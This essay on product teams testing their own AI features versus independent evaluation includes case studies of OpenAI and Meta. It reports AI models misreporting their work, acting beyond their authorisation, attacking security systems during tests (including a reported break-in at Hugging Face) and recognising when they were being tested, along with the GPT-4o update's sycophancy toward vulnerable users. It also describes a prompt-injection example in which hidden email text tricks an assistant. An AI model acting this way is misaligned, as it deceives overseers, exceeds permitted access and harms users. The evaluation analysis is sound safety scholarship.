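# Self-testing by product teams versus independent safety evaluation

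## Who tests an AI feature before launch, and what independence means

Safety testing of an AI feature means searching, before release, for ways the feature could harm its users or anyone else. Often the product team does this itself, which is called self-testing. The product team is the group that builds and ships the feature, and its managers judge it by the feature's launch and use. It writes some tests, runs them, reads the results and decides whether to go ahead. The alternative is to give some or all of the work to another department, a hired firm, or an outsider with no obligations to the company. Aerospace engineers and accountants were debating the same choice long before AI companies faced it, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

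A product team that tests its own feature knows how it works and is there to test every launch. But the team also has reasons to find few problems and to play down those it finds. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* quotes Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, complaining in a workshop keynote that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". When a team writes its own tests, it may never look in the right place, and when it also grades the results, it may explain away the problems it finds. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between developers' limited ability to foresee the risks of their own systems and incentives that discourage caution.

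### One feature and its possible testers

In an invented example, a product team is adding an assistant to an email program that will read a user's inbox each morning and write a short summary. At the design stage, the team decides that the assistant will read whole threads and attachments. It builds a prototype, lets a few hundred colleagues try it, fixes what they complain about, holds a launch meeting and releases the feature. After that, the team ships a new version every few weeks.

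The summaries could go wrong in many ways. One might drop the "not" from a clinic's message about a medicine. A fraudster could hide instructions in an email, as white text on a white background, to warn the user that her bank needs her password. The assistant might follow them, because it receives the user's wishes and the fraudster's email as one stream of text. A summary on a locked phone could reveal a pregnancy to anyone who picks it up. Summaries might be far worse for Tamil email than for English email, and perhaps nobody on the team reads Tamil.

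The product team can test for all this from the first week. Its engineers write sample emails, run each new version on them and read the failures. A central team, whose members work for the same company but outside the product team's reporting line, typically sees the assistant some weeks before launch, while also handling requests from a dozen other teams. It often specialises in red teaming, which means looking for failures by acting as an attacker or a careless user. A contracted evaluator is an outsider invited by the company on terms it accepts, such as a security firm with two weeks' access to the unreleased version. An independent evaluator is an outsider whose selection, pay and right to publish do not depend on the company, such as a university group, a public body or a journalist. Independent evaluators start on launch day with an ordinary user's account, unless a law or the company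 gives them access earlier.

Writers on auditing usually classify these testers as first, second or third parties, but they disagree about who belongs in each category. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) calls an audit by the developing team first-party and an audit by others inside the company second-party, so the central team would be a second party. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) counts any audit that a company makes of its own products as first-party, and an audit by a firm it hires as third-party. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) reserves "third-party" for organisations with no contract with the developer, which makes the hired firm a second party. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to pay for "independent" audits, which AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics' *A diverse auditing ecosystem is needed to uncover algorithmic risks* describes as second-party, so readers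 of a test report need to check what "independent" means in it.

### The parts of independence

The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993), a committee's review of how NASA checked the shuttle's software, treats independence as a testing team's freedom to work "without interference or restraint", and divides it into three parts. Technical independence means that the testers took no part in the development, form their own view of the problem and, where practical, use their own tools. Managerial independence means that an organisation outside the development programme is responsible for the testing, and that the testers decide what to examine, how and when, and which problems to pursue. The committee wanted findings to go to the developers and the system's managers at the same time, which prevents anyone from softening them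 before the managers see them. Financial independence means that the developers do not control the testers' budget, so a programme short of money cannot divert it. NASA's *IV&V Overview* lists the same three parts and credits them to the engineering body IEEE.

The shuttle, though, had a customer. NASA commissioned the software and could send in whomever it liked to check it. Nobody stands in that position towards an email assistant for the public. The company owns the model, decides who sees it before release and holds the results, so access and publication have to join the list. For an AI feature, independence comes down to who selects the tester, who pays, who grants access, who decides what the tester may publish, and who can dismiss the tester. For the email assistant the usual answers would be these:

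| | Product team | Central team | Contracted evaluator | Independent evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selects the tester | Product manager | Company executives | The company | A regulator, a funder or the tester |
| Pays | Product budget | Separate company budget | The company | Public money, grants or the tester |
| Grants access | Product manager | Company rules | The company, by contract | The law, or nobody before launch |
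| Decides on publication | The company | The company | The company, by approval | The tester |
| Can dismiss | Product manager | An executive outside the product line | The company, by not renewing | Nobody at the company |

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the terms of such a contract. OpenAI invites the assessors and offers to pay all of them, though some decline payment, and the payment never depends on the result. Outside laboratories apply their own methods, sometimes to models without the usual safeguards. They need OpenAI's written approval before they publish anything about an unreleased model, and OpenAI says it uses this review to check confidentiality and factual accuracy. OpenAI calls such assessments independent, and many of them are in the committee's technical sense, but they are not independent in selection, access or publication.

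An auditor whose fee doesn't depend on the result may still suspect that future work, or continued access, depends on a favourable finding, as Brundage and colleagues point out. They also judge that internal audit departments, however separate from the product teams, are too close to the company to give outsiders credible assurance. The National Research Council likewise says that when a company's own separate team does the testing, true managerial and financial independence disappears "at least from the customer's perspective". A central team may be independent enough of the email team to say that the assistant is dangerous, but outsiders may still doubt it when it says the assistant is safe, because it belongs to the same company.

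Some scholars would drop the idea of independence altogether. *Examining Audit Relations* argues that autonomy is impossible where management pays for the audit, hires and fires the auditor and is the auditor's main contact, and that regulators would do better to examine this relationship openly than to keep trying to make auditors "more" independent. This seems right as an objection to treating independence as a single quality that a tester has or lacks. It is a weaker objection to the separate parts of independence, because a company can change one without the others. For example, it can give the central team a budget that no product manager controls and still choose the team's head.

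### Knowledge and objectivity

None of these parts makes a tester good at the job. A tester also needs domain knowledge, which means knowing how the feature works, who uses it and what harm looks like in that use. People further from the product tend to have less of it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by an industry body of AI developers, credits internal teams with deep knowledge of their systems and outside assessors with independent methods and specialist expertise. Testing the email assistant takes both inside and outside knowledge. The engineer who built it knows that it cuts off threads after a certain length and will test what happens at the cut, while a nurse who has never seen the code knows which words in a clinic's message could hurt someone if they were missing.

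EU rules for platform audits, available on EUR-Lex, treat independence and expertise differently. An auditing organisation may subcontract expertise that it lacks. The auditor and its subcontractors must each meet the conditions on independence and objectivity, but they need to meet the conditions on technical expertise only jointly. Testers can pool their knowledge, but one member who lacks independence compromises the group's work. According to *Independence and Competence?* (2006), British and American reformers responding to Enron and the other corporate scandals of that period focused mostly on whether auditors were independent and much less on whether they were competent.

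Unlike independence, objectivity is a state of mind, a readiness to follow the evidence, and a contract cannot show whether someone has it. A conscientious engineer can be objective about her own feature, while an academic who has made a career of criticising the company may not be. Bias can also affect honest people, including professional auditors, without their noticing. Independence is worth defining by its parts because outsiders can check them.

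### Four steps between a harm and its prevention

Accountants have long treated the quality of an audit as a product of chances. In 1981 DeAngelo defined it as the joint probability that an auditor discovers a breach in the client's accounting system and reports it, a definition that Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, count among the two most cited. Testing before a launch needs a step at either end, because a tester may never look at the launch and a company may ignore the report:

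share of harms prevented = coverage × chance of finding × chance of reporting × chance of action

The first factor, coverage, is the share of serious harms that are in launches the tester examines. The chance of finding is the share of those harms that the tester notices, the chance of reporting is the share of noticed harms that the tester reports at their true severity, and the chance of action is the share of reported harms that the company then fixes or keeps from release. Suppose an engineer on the email team tries one hidden instruction and the assistant obeys it. She logs it as a rare, low-priority case, and the launch manager postpones the fix to the next version, so the harm reaches users even though her test found it.

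The product team is present at every launch, but a central team of twenty people in a company with hundreds of launches needs a triage rule to decide which ones get closer review. Outsiders can extend coverage because there are so many of them. *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* (Longpre, 2025) observes that AI systems reach about a billion people in dozens of languages, some of which probably nobody on the internal teams speaks fluently, and that any user, doctor or lawyer can report a flaw. Those reports mostly come after launch.

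Domain knowledge and independence both affect the second step, finding problems. A tester further from the team that built the feature knows less about it but also takes less for granted, so it is hard to predict from distance alone how likely the tester is to find problems.

Incentives affect every step that involves judgement, including how hard a tester looks, how seriously he describes what he found and whether a manager delays a release because of it. They can even affect coverage if the product team fills in the form that determines whether the central team gets involved. The formula has no separate term for independence, which instead reduces the pressure that the launch date puts on the people who find and report problems. The company still decides whether to act on the findings, unless someone outside it can stop the launch or it has agreed in advance that certain results are launch-blocking,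 meaning that they hold up the release until someone resolves them.

Distance also causes problems at the later steps. US Air Force officials told the shuttle committee that the further a testing team is from daily development, the longer its findings take to reach the developers, and acting on a late finding can conflict with a fixed launch date. Even outsiders with no reason to keep quiet may be unlikely to report what they find, partly because they may not know where to send it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that only three allowed anonymous reports. Many of the researchers consulted for the paper did not know which channels existed.

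### A worked example

The following numbers are invented to show how the factors combine. A product team tests every launch, finds half of the serious harms, reports 60% of what it finds, and gets action on half of what it reports. A central team is better at finding harms, reporting them and getting action, but it reviews only a fifth of launches.

| | Coverage | Finding | Reporting | Action | Harms prevented |
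|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product team | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 15% |
| Central team, typical fifth of launches | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.7 | 9% |
| Central team, after triage | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.7 | 28% |

The central team prevents 47% of serious harms in the launches it reviews, about three times the product team's rate. But it reviews only one launch in five, so if those launches are chosen at random, it prevents fewer serious harms across the company than the product team does. If triage is good enough that the reviewed fifth holds 60% of the serious harms, the central team prevents 28% of the company's total. The two teams prevent equal numbers when that fifth holds about 32% of the harms, so triage has to do noticeably better than random selection before the central team is the better single choice.

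The same arithmetic shows which improvements would do little good. With perfect tools, the product team would find every harm but still prevent only 30% of them, because it plays down or defers the rest. Without triage, the central team would prevent only 20% even with perfect detection, honesty and authority, because it seldom sees a launch.

The formula omits false alarms, which delay harmless launches and reduce the goodwill a tester needs when the next alarm is real. It also omits harms that never arise because developers expect a check. According to the National Research Council, the Air Force believed that the mere presence of a capable outside team made developers more careful. If that holds for AI features, the formula underestimates how much harm any respected tester prevents.

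### When a second tester helps

A company can use more than one tester, and most arguments for outside evaluation are arguments for adding one. A second tester helps more if it misses different harms from the first. Suppose that each of two testers misses 40% of the harms in the email assistant. If their misses are statistically independent, meaning that one tester missing a harm doesn't change the chance that the other misses it, they jointly miss 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If both use the same checklist and miss whatever it omits, they can jointly miss as much as 40%, in which case the second tester adds confidence without finding any more harms. They can also jointly miss less than 16% if the second tester deliberately looks where the first does not, for instance by spending the whole two weeks on Tamil email.

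The shuttle committee wanted extra checks on any software that testers had to share with developers, so that a common tool could not hide an error from both. It thought a company's internal testing team was prone to omissions because testers and developers work in the same culture. It also warned that testers who share the developers' checklists and attend the same reviews may unconsciously approve a faulty group decision. Researchers have run experiments on programmers who test their own code because of a related worry that people overlook in testing what they overlooked in building. NASA writes in its software engineering handbook that problems in major projects such as the shuttle came to light well into operations, even though some of the agency's best engineers had worked on those projects. It attributes these discoveries to new methods, tools and perspectives.

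According to the Frontier Model Forum, an outside assessor can confirm a developer's work by repeating its tests or reviewing its methods, or can test the same safety claim with its own methods, which the Forum calls robustness. Repeating the tests can catch errors in execution, such as a scoring mistake or a result that depends on the wording of one prompt, but not a harm that the original tests did not cover. If an outside firm reruns the email team's sample messages and gets the same scores, it has shown that the scores are right. But if none of those messages contained hidden text, neither the firm nor the team has learned how the feature handles it.

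Overlap also matters at the invented company when both teams test and the central team reviews only the triaged fifth of launches. If, in those launches, the central team stops every harm the product team would have stopped and some more, the two teams together prevent 34% of serious harms. They prevent 39% if their successes are independent, and 43% if they never stop the same harm. The three cases use the same staff and hours and differ only in what the central team chooses to look for.

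## OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company has described this failed launch in enough detail for outsiders to follow what its tests covered and how it acted on the results. Most of what outsiders know about the review comes from OpenAI's own account of its mistake, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

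The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff watched early usage and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as they had intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation, to reduce the damage quickly. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) reports that OpenAI put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, so even a few days of use involved a great many conversations.

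### Sycophancy and the reward signal

A sycophantic model tells people what they want to hear, even if it is false or bad for them. Flattery is a mild form of this, but OpenAI wrote that the update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Georgetown Law collected reports from users, including one who had told ChatGPT about stopping medication and hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

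The update's sycophancy probably came from reinforcement learning, the last stage of training. In this stage, the model writes several responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

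In an invented example of how that can happen, a user describes a bad business plan, and the model writes one candid reply and one flattering reply. The main signal gives the candid reply a higher score, but the thumbs signal favours the flattering one. If the thumbs signal has weight *w*, the total reward is (1 − *w*) × main + *w* × thumbs.

| | Main signal | Thumbs signal | Total at *w* = 0 | Total at *w* = 0.2 | Total at *w* = 0.4 |
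|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid reply | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Flattering reply | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

The flattering reply wins once *w* passes 0.375. If two engineers each propose a change that moves a fifth of the weight towards pleasing answers, each change passes when tested alone, but the two together make the model flatter users. OpenAI suspects something similar happened with the update, which combined changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data that had each looked beneficial individually. It called this an early assessment and did not publish the weights, so the explanation is plausible but outsiders cannot confirm it.

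### What the review tested

OpenAI put new versions of its models through four kinds of check, and only the safety evaluations were described as blocking.

| Check | Who judged the model | What it measured | Role in the launch decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | OpenAI, using fixed sets of test prompts | Maths, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Evidence of usefulness |
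| Spot checks | Experienced model designers at OpenAI | How the model felt in conversation | Advice |
| Safety evaluations | OpenAI, with outside red teamers for some launches | Mostly help given to malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | Blocking, except that tests of hallucination and deception mainly tracked progress |
| A/B tests | A small number of users | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences, usage | Evidence that users liked it |

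The spot checkers knew the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, and their job was to notice what automated tests missed. OpenAI doesn't say whether they belonged to the group that built the update, so they may have been a product team testing its own work or something closer to a central team.

Outside red teamers took part only if a launch involved a frontier model, meaning one near the limit of current capabilities, or a risky new product surface. The April update probably did not qualify, since OpenAI expected it to be fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance. Because the rule selected launches by capability or novelty, it would have covered a model that could help to build a weapon, but it could miss a personality change in an existing product that reached hundreds of millions of people.

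### Where the harm got through

The update went through review, so the losses came after the first step, coverage. The largest was probably at the second step, finding. None of OpenAI's pre-deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy, although the Model Spec prohibited it and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI researchers were also working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the deployment process.

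Some of the spot checkers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. Nobody suppressed this warning, and it reached the people deciding on the launch, but it was weak because the testers had not identified what was wrong or how much harm it could do.

OpenAI's staff considered whether to withhold an update that had done well in evaluations and A/B tests "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", and they launched it because users had responded well. OpenAI later called this "the wrong call". In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on OpenAI's post, software developer Willison (2025) judges that the company's biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the hands-on testers.

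That judgement is easier to make with hindsight. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and it does not say how many of them had also felt slightly off to someone. If most had, and had turned out harmless, overruling the testers was a reasonable habit that failed once. Even so, OpenAI could have acted on the testers' unease without giving them a veto, by holding the update for a few days while someone worked out what they were noticing. The delay would have done little harm, because nobody outside the company was waiting for the release.

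### A/B tests as safety evidence

In an A/B test, a company gives some users the new version of a product while others keep the old one, and compares how the two groups behave. Companies rely on these tests because the users are real and bring their own questions, and because differences between two large random groups are unlikely to be due to chance. If an update makes ChatGPT slow or useless for homework, an A/B test will probably reveal it.

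Users may enjoy sycophancy even when it harms them. The April test measured thumbs ratings, preferences and usage, all of which can improve when a model flatters people. Thumbs data had also helped train the update, so a good test result partly reflected what the model had been trained to do. The test therefore could not expose an error in the training target, although it appeared to provide a second piece of evidence alongside the offline evaluations.

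Averages also hide rare harms. Suppose that each version handles 100,000 conversations, and that in 100 of them the user describes a delusion or a plan to stop taking medicine. The old version satisfies 70% of all users. The new version satisfies 72% of the ordinary users and none of the vulnerable ones, the result that would lower its score the most. Its overall score is still 71.9%, so the launch team sees an improvement of almost two points. If the vulnerable users are satisfied with their answers, the score is slightly higher.

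In its first statement on the episode, which Georgetown Law quotes, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A user can give a thumbs-up to advice that he regrets months later, and the colleague or relative he was encouraged to confront doesn't get to rate the conversation.

The problem was more with what OpenAI measured than with the random comparison. OpenAI could have run the same experiment and asked trained readers to score a sample of conversations from each group for undue agreement, especially those about health or mental distress. This would raise privacy questions and still expose some users to the new version before anyone knew it was safe. OpenAI's later promise to give interactive testing more weight before any user receives a model partly addresses the second problem, since the people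 in an A/B test are users too.

### Would an independent tester have stopped it?

On one explanation, the update reached the public because no independent evaluator could stop it. OpenAI wanted people to like its product, and its own staff judged the evidence. When user ratings conflicted with expert doubts, they chose to launch. Georgetown Law notes that OpenAI had dissolved one of its safety teams in May 2024, and that the *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that the company had substantially reduced the time and resources for safety testing. These facts make commercial pressure a plausible cause, but they do not show why the people who approved this update did so. In July 2025 Georgetown Law was still asking who had authorised it and through what process.

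The rival explanation is that OpenAI measured the wrong things and had no rule for acting on doubts it could not measure. To compare the two explanations, suppose that only the tester had been different. A contracted evaluator who arrived a week before launch, reran the offline evaluations and studied the A/B results would have found that everything looked good. She might also have talked to the model for an afternoon and felt that something was off. But she would have had less experience of earlier versions than OpenAI's model designers, and under OpenAI's practice at the time her unease would have counted for no more than theirs, so the update would still have gone out.

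OpenAI would have delayed the update if it had kept its own testers but adopted a rule that unexplained doubts about a model's behaviour hold up its release. The release rule therefore affected the outcome more than who employed the testers, which supports the explanation based on measurement and decision rules.

This comparison slightly understates the value of independence because it assumes that the outside evaluator would use OpenAI's tests. A technically independent evaluator, free to choose her own tests, might have included one for sycophancy, since such tests already existed. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic, a rival developer, assembled 266 common misconceptions and found that preference models, which predict the answers people will favour, often ranked a convincing sycophantic answer above a more accurate one. Georgetown Law, which describes that study, also lists two public collections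 of sycophancy tests and cites research in which larger models were more sycophantic.

Even so, a model can correctly deny that lava is the only hazard in an eruption and still congratulate a user on giving up his medicine, so tests of factual agreement might also have given the April update a good score. To catch the problem, a tester would have had to ask what agreement could do to a person in a crisis, and would have needed enough time to hold long conversations of that kind. A clinician might have thought of this sooner than an auditor. Independence could have helped by letting such a person choose the test. It could also have helped at the launch decision, if someone without a stake in the launch had weighed the ratings against the doubts.

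### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's main promise on 2 May reversed the rule that had failed. It would formally treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, and would act on rough measurements or testers' impressions "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to the deployment process. It planned to let volunteers try some models before launch, and it would publish the known limitations of small updates as well as large ones.

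Apart from the volunteers, these changes gave no new role to anyone outside OpenAI. They fit the company's diagnosis that it had misread its evidence, but outsiders still have to trust what OpenAI says. A Georgetown Law brief found that by the end of July 2025, OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone to verify them separately. The brief also warns that while the April version's flattery was obvious, later models might flatter users more skillfully. That would be harder to notice in a spot check, and users might rate it even more highly.

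Later releases suggest a more formal process. In 2025 OpenAI reserved its system cards, public reports on a model's safety tests, for big new launches. In October 2026 it published one, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), for an update to two existing models. The card has sections on simulated conversations about mental health and on deceptive interactions with users. Testing for such harms had evidently become part of releasing an incremental update, though failing a published test would not necessarily block the release.

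### A launch that in-house tests stopped

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October. The *Wall Street Journal* report *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) attributes the decision to concerns that researchers raised during internal testing. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. However, it was less honest than the previous version about what it had and had not done, and more likely to continue tasks without asking users for permission, sometimes turning to outside tools even where that might be unsafe.

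Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, acknowledged the model's improvements, including that it was less lazy. But she said in a statement quoted in the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization". As in April 2025, OpenAI's own testers had warned about a version that was better in ways users would value, but this time the company accepted the warning.

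The warning was much more definite than that of the spot checkers in 2025, who could say only that the model felt different. When OpenAI released the preceding model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, it reported new alignment tests, which examine whether a model does what people intend and stays within the limits they set. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections on deception in coding work, a broken search tool and obeying restrictions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in simulations of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the model before it. With these results for comparison, staff can say that a new version has become worse and describe how.

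In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then paused some of its frontier training for two weeks and raised its alignment thresholds, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It also built a new test from the incident, which gives models very hard tasks and a tempting chance to attack the surrounding security systems. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, attempted an attack in 56% of tests, while GPT-6 Astra attempted none.

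OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that models like GPT-6 Astra had to pass before even its own staff could use them. On the day it confirmed the shelving, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document a model's safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A check at that stage has an advantage over one just before launch, when the company has already spent the money and people expect the product.

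OpenAI's commercial position also differed. Flattery had raised the ratings in 2025, whereas a model that misreports its work annoys the customers who pay for that work, so safety staff and product managers had more reason to agree. OpenAI also had a flagship model less than a month old, which made it easier to skip the next one. The decision followed a summer of widely reported misbehaviour by AI systems, so a harmful release would have drawn more attention than in April 2025. Any of these factors might have been decisive, and comparing two launches is not enough to separate their effects from the effect of better tests.

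The two cases show that OpenAI could reach opposite decisions when judging its own models. Outsiders had some part in the wider process, since the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the evaluation group Apollo Research had both run alignment tests on GPT-6 Astra. But according to the reports on GPT-6.1 Astra, the findings came from OpenAI's researchers, and OpenAI itself set the standard and decided that the model had not met it. A company's own testers can stop a major release when they have a specific measurement and managers have accepted beforehand that it matters.

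It is harder to judge from outside whether OpenAI keeps to the same standard for release. On 17 November it published the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which, unlike GPT-6.1 Astra, it released. According to the company's summary, the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, which is similar to one of the weaknesses that had held back GPT-6.1 Astra. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a critical reading of the card, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) argues that tests become more misleading as models improve, so similar scores mean lost ground. An outsider would need the threshold and both models' scores on the same tests to know whether GPT-6.2 Astra met the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra missed or whether OpenAI had changed the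 standard.

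## Meta's launch reviews, where product teams decide when people review

At OpenAI, people weighed the evidence on both the GPT-4o update and GPT-6.1 Astra before deciding whether to release them. A company that changes its products every day can't give each change that much attention. Privacy reviewers at Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, were covering an average of 1,200 products, features and data practices a month by January 2024, according to the company's *Investing in Privacy* (2024). A year later, Meta (2025) reported 1,400 a month. In spring 2025 the company began handing most of its risk reviews to an AI system that works largely from the product teams' own answers.

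### Reviews before 2025

Until then, people did almost all of this work. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, which draws on internal documents and interviews with current and former employees, describes teams of reviewers who asked whether a new feature could violate users' privacy, harm minors, or spread misleading or toxic content. Staff called these privacy and integrity reviews. Risk assessors had to approve every update before it went out to users. The reviewers were also a central team, at least for privacy. Meta's *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* (2021) describes a "dedicated Privacy Review function" and a central privacy organisation.

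The privacy reviews are a legal requirement. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, placed Facebook, as Meta was then called, under a privacy order in 2012. In 2019 the US government alleged that the company had violated the order, and a stricter version followed as part of a $5 billion settlement. The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) requires a privacy review before the company introduces any new or modified product, service or practice. The review must assess the risks to users' information, the safeguards, and whether users receive enough notice, and the company must record the decision. For products that present a material risk, such as those directed to minors or involving health data, the company must also write a report that lists the known safeguards it chose not to adopt and explains why.

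The FTC's order covers only personal information. It uses "integrity" to mean protecting data from corruption, whereas Meta's integrity reviews dealt with matters such as violent content and falsehoods. The order therefore gave the privacy reviews some legal protection that the integrity reviews lacked. But it does not specify who or what carries out the review, so it did not guarantee that a person would do either kind.

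### The process that replaced them

Under the new process, the product team fills in a questionnaire about its project. In most cases, it then receives an "instant decision" from the AI system, which identifies areas of risk and sets requirements for addressing them. The team itself verifies that it has met those requirements before launch. People still review some projects, including those that involve new risks or on which the team wants more feedback, but no longer by default. According to NPR, the product team decides whether people review its project.

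According to the internal documents, Meta plans to automate up to 90% of all risk assessments. That figure counts every assessment equally, whether it covers a reworded menu or a new chatbot. The effect on safety could therefore be small or large, depending on how many of the serious risks are in the tenth that people would still review. If the same share applied to the 1,400 monthly privacy reviews, people would handle 140 of them.

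Users in the European Union may see less of a change. An internal announcement said Meta's European headquarters in Ireland would keep decision-making and oversight over products and user data in the EU, though NPR does not report whether people will review more launches as a result.

### Meta's argument for automation

Michel Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for product, made the company's case in March 2026 in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*. Meta conducts tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year, and experts often spent hours gathering information and filling in standard forms before a review could start. According to Protti, AI now fills in much of the paperwork and shows teams early on which requirements apply to their product. It also scans proposals for gaps while engineers are still writing the code, when a redesign is easy.

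Protti also argues that AI applies standards more consistently, can check products against hundreds of changing data protection laws, and frees experts from routine work to concentrate on novel and high-impact cases. Meta told NPR that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", still used human expertise for novel and complex issues, and was auditing the automated decisions on projects that no person had assessed. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade in public policy at Facebook, agreed that a company wanting both speed and quality would need more AI, but thought such systems needed human checks.

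The argument about experts' time is a good one, because a reviewer who has to clear dozens of trivial changes a week will probably read the dangerous one too quickly. It would be even stronger if Meta had kept all its reviewers and given them more time for the hard cases. But in October 2025 the company cut staff from its risk organisation, and most of those leaving had reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks, according to a *New York Times* report relayed in The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025). AI would review low-risk updates, with a human audit later, and people would still review products with high or novel risks.

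Protti writes that "the results are clear", but he gives no error rate for the automated decisions, no comparison with the human reviewers and no audit findings. Meta does not appear to have published these elsewhere. Protti does say that experts are double-checking the AI's first pass, which could mean that they confirm each decision before launch or that they look at some decisions afterwards. For low-risk updates, the October account suggests the latter.

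It is also unclear what counts as low-risk. The documents that NPR reviewed show that Meta was considering automating reviews for AI safety, youth risk and integrity. This need not contradict the company's statement, since some changes in these areas are low-risk, such as moving a button in an app for teenagers. But it means that the subject of a launch alone does not determine whether a person reviews it. Someone has to judge how risky each project is, and much of the information for that judgement comes from the product team.

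### Incentives and context

Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts. He said privacy is "not what they are primarily evaluated on" and the company does not give them incentives to prioritize it. Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. Krieger said some earlier self-assessments of this kind had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". He accepted that automation could streamline the reviews, but thought their quality would suffer if Meta took it too far.

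The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, objects to the automated reviewer as well as to the team that fills in the form. In *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025) argue that knowing a product's technical structure is not enough, because risk depends on the social context in which people use it. For example, Meta's AI app published users' questions to its chatbot on a public feed. Many users did not realise this, and some had asked about a skin rash or an ongoing legal case. A form could have accurately recorded that the feed was public, but a reviewer would have had to guess what users would believe about the feed to see the danger.

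EPIC's lawyers also argue that AI can only repeat patterns in its training data, so a system trained on Meta's past approvals would approve similar products and could not recognise a new kind of risk. This claim is too strong for current AI, because language models can identify problems that nobody has labelled for them. A model given information about the public feed might well flag that users may not understand it. The worry about past approvals is more serious, but it depends on how Meta built and instructed the system, which the company has not explained in detail. Human reviewers learn from precedent too, and a company that has always tolerated a certain risk will probably train both its staff and its software to tolerate it.

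### Triage by the team that wants to launch

Suppose a team wants to suggest group chats to people who often visit the same place. On the questionnaire, the team truthfully answers that the feature collects no new data, since it uses location data the app already has, and that it isn't aimed at minors. The system returns a low-risk decision and requires an off switch, which the team adds. Nobody asks which places the feature will use, and after launch it suggests a group chat to patients of an addiction clinic, revealing their names to one another.

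The team answered every question honestly, but it was never asked the one that mattered. Incentives make things worse when an answer is uncertain. A manager who isn't sure whether a change could affect teenagers may have to wait for a human review after answering yes. Answering no lets the team launch without waiting, and a wrong answer has no consequences for the team unless somebody checks.

Teams can also be sincerely wrong about their own product. The FTC's 2023 *Proposed Decision and Order* describes coding errors in Messenger Kids, a Facebook app for children under 13 in which parents had to approve every contact. In 2018 and 2019, the errors allowed children in some circumstances to join group chats and video calls with people their parents had not approved. In one case, users of the ordinary Messenger app could add others to a video call already under way, and the safeguards for children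 did not work with that feature. The team would presumably have said yes if asked whether children could talk only to approved contacts. These errors predate the 2020 order, so they are not evidence about either of the later review systems, but questionnaires are bad at finding faults of this kind. Code scanning, or the automated red-teaming tools that attack a feature directly, would have a better chance.

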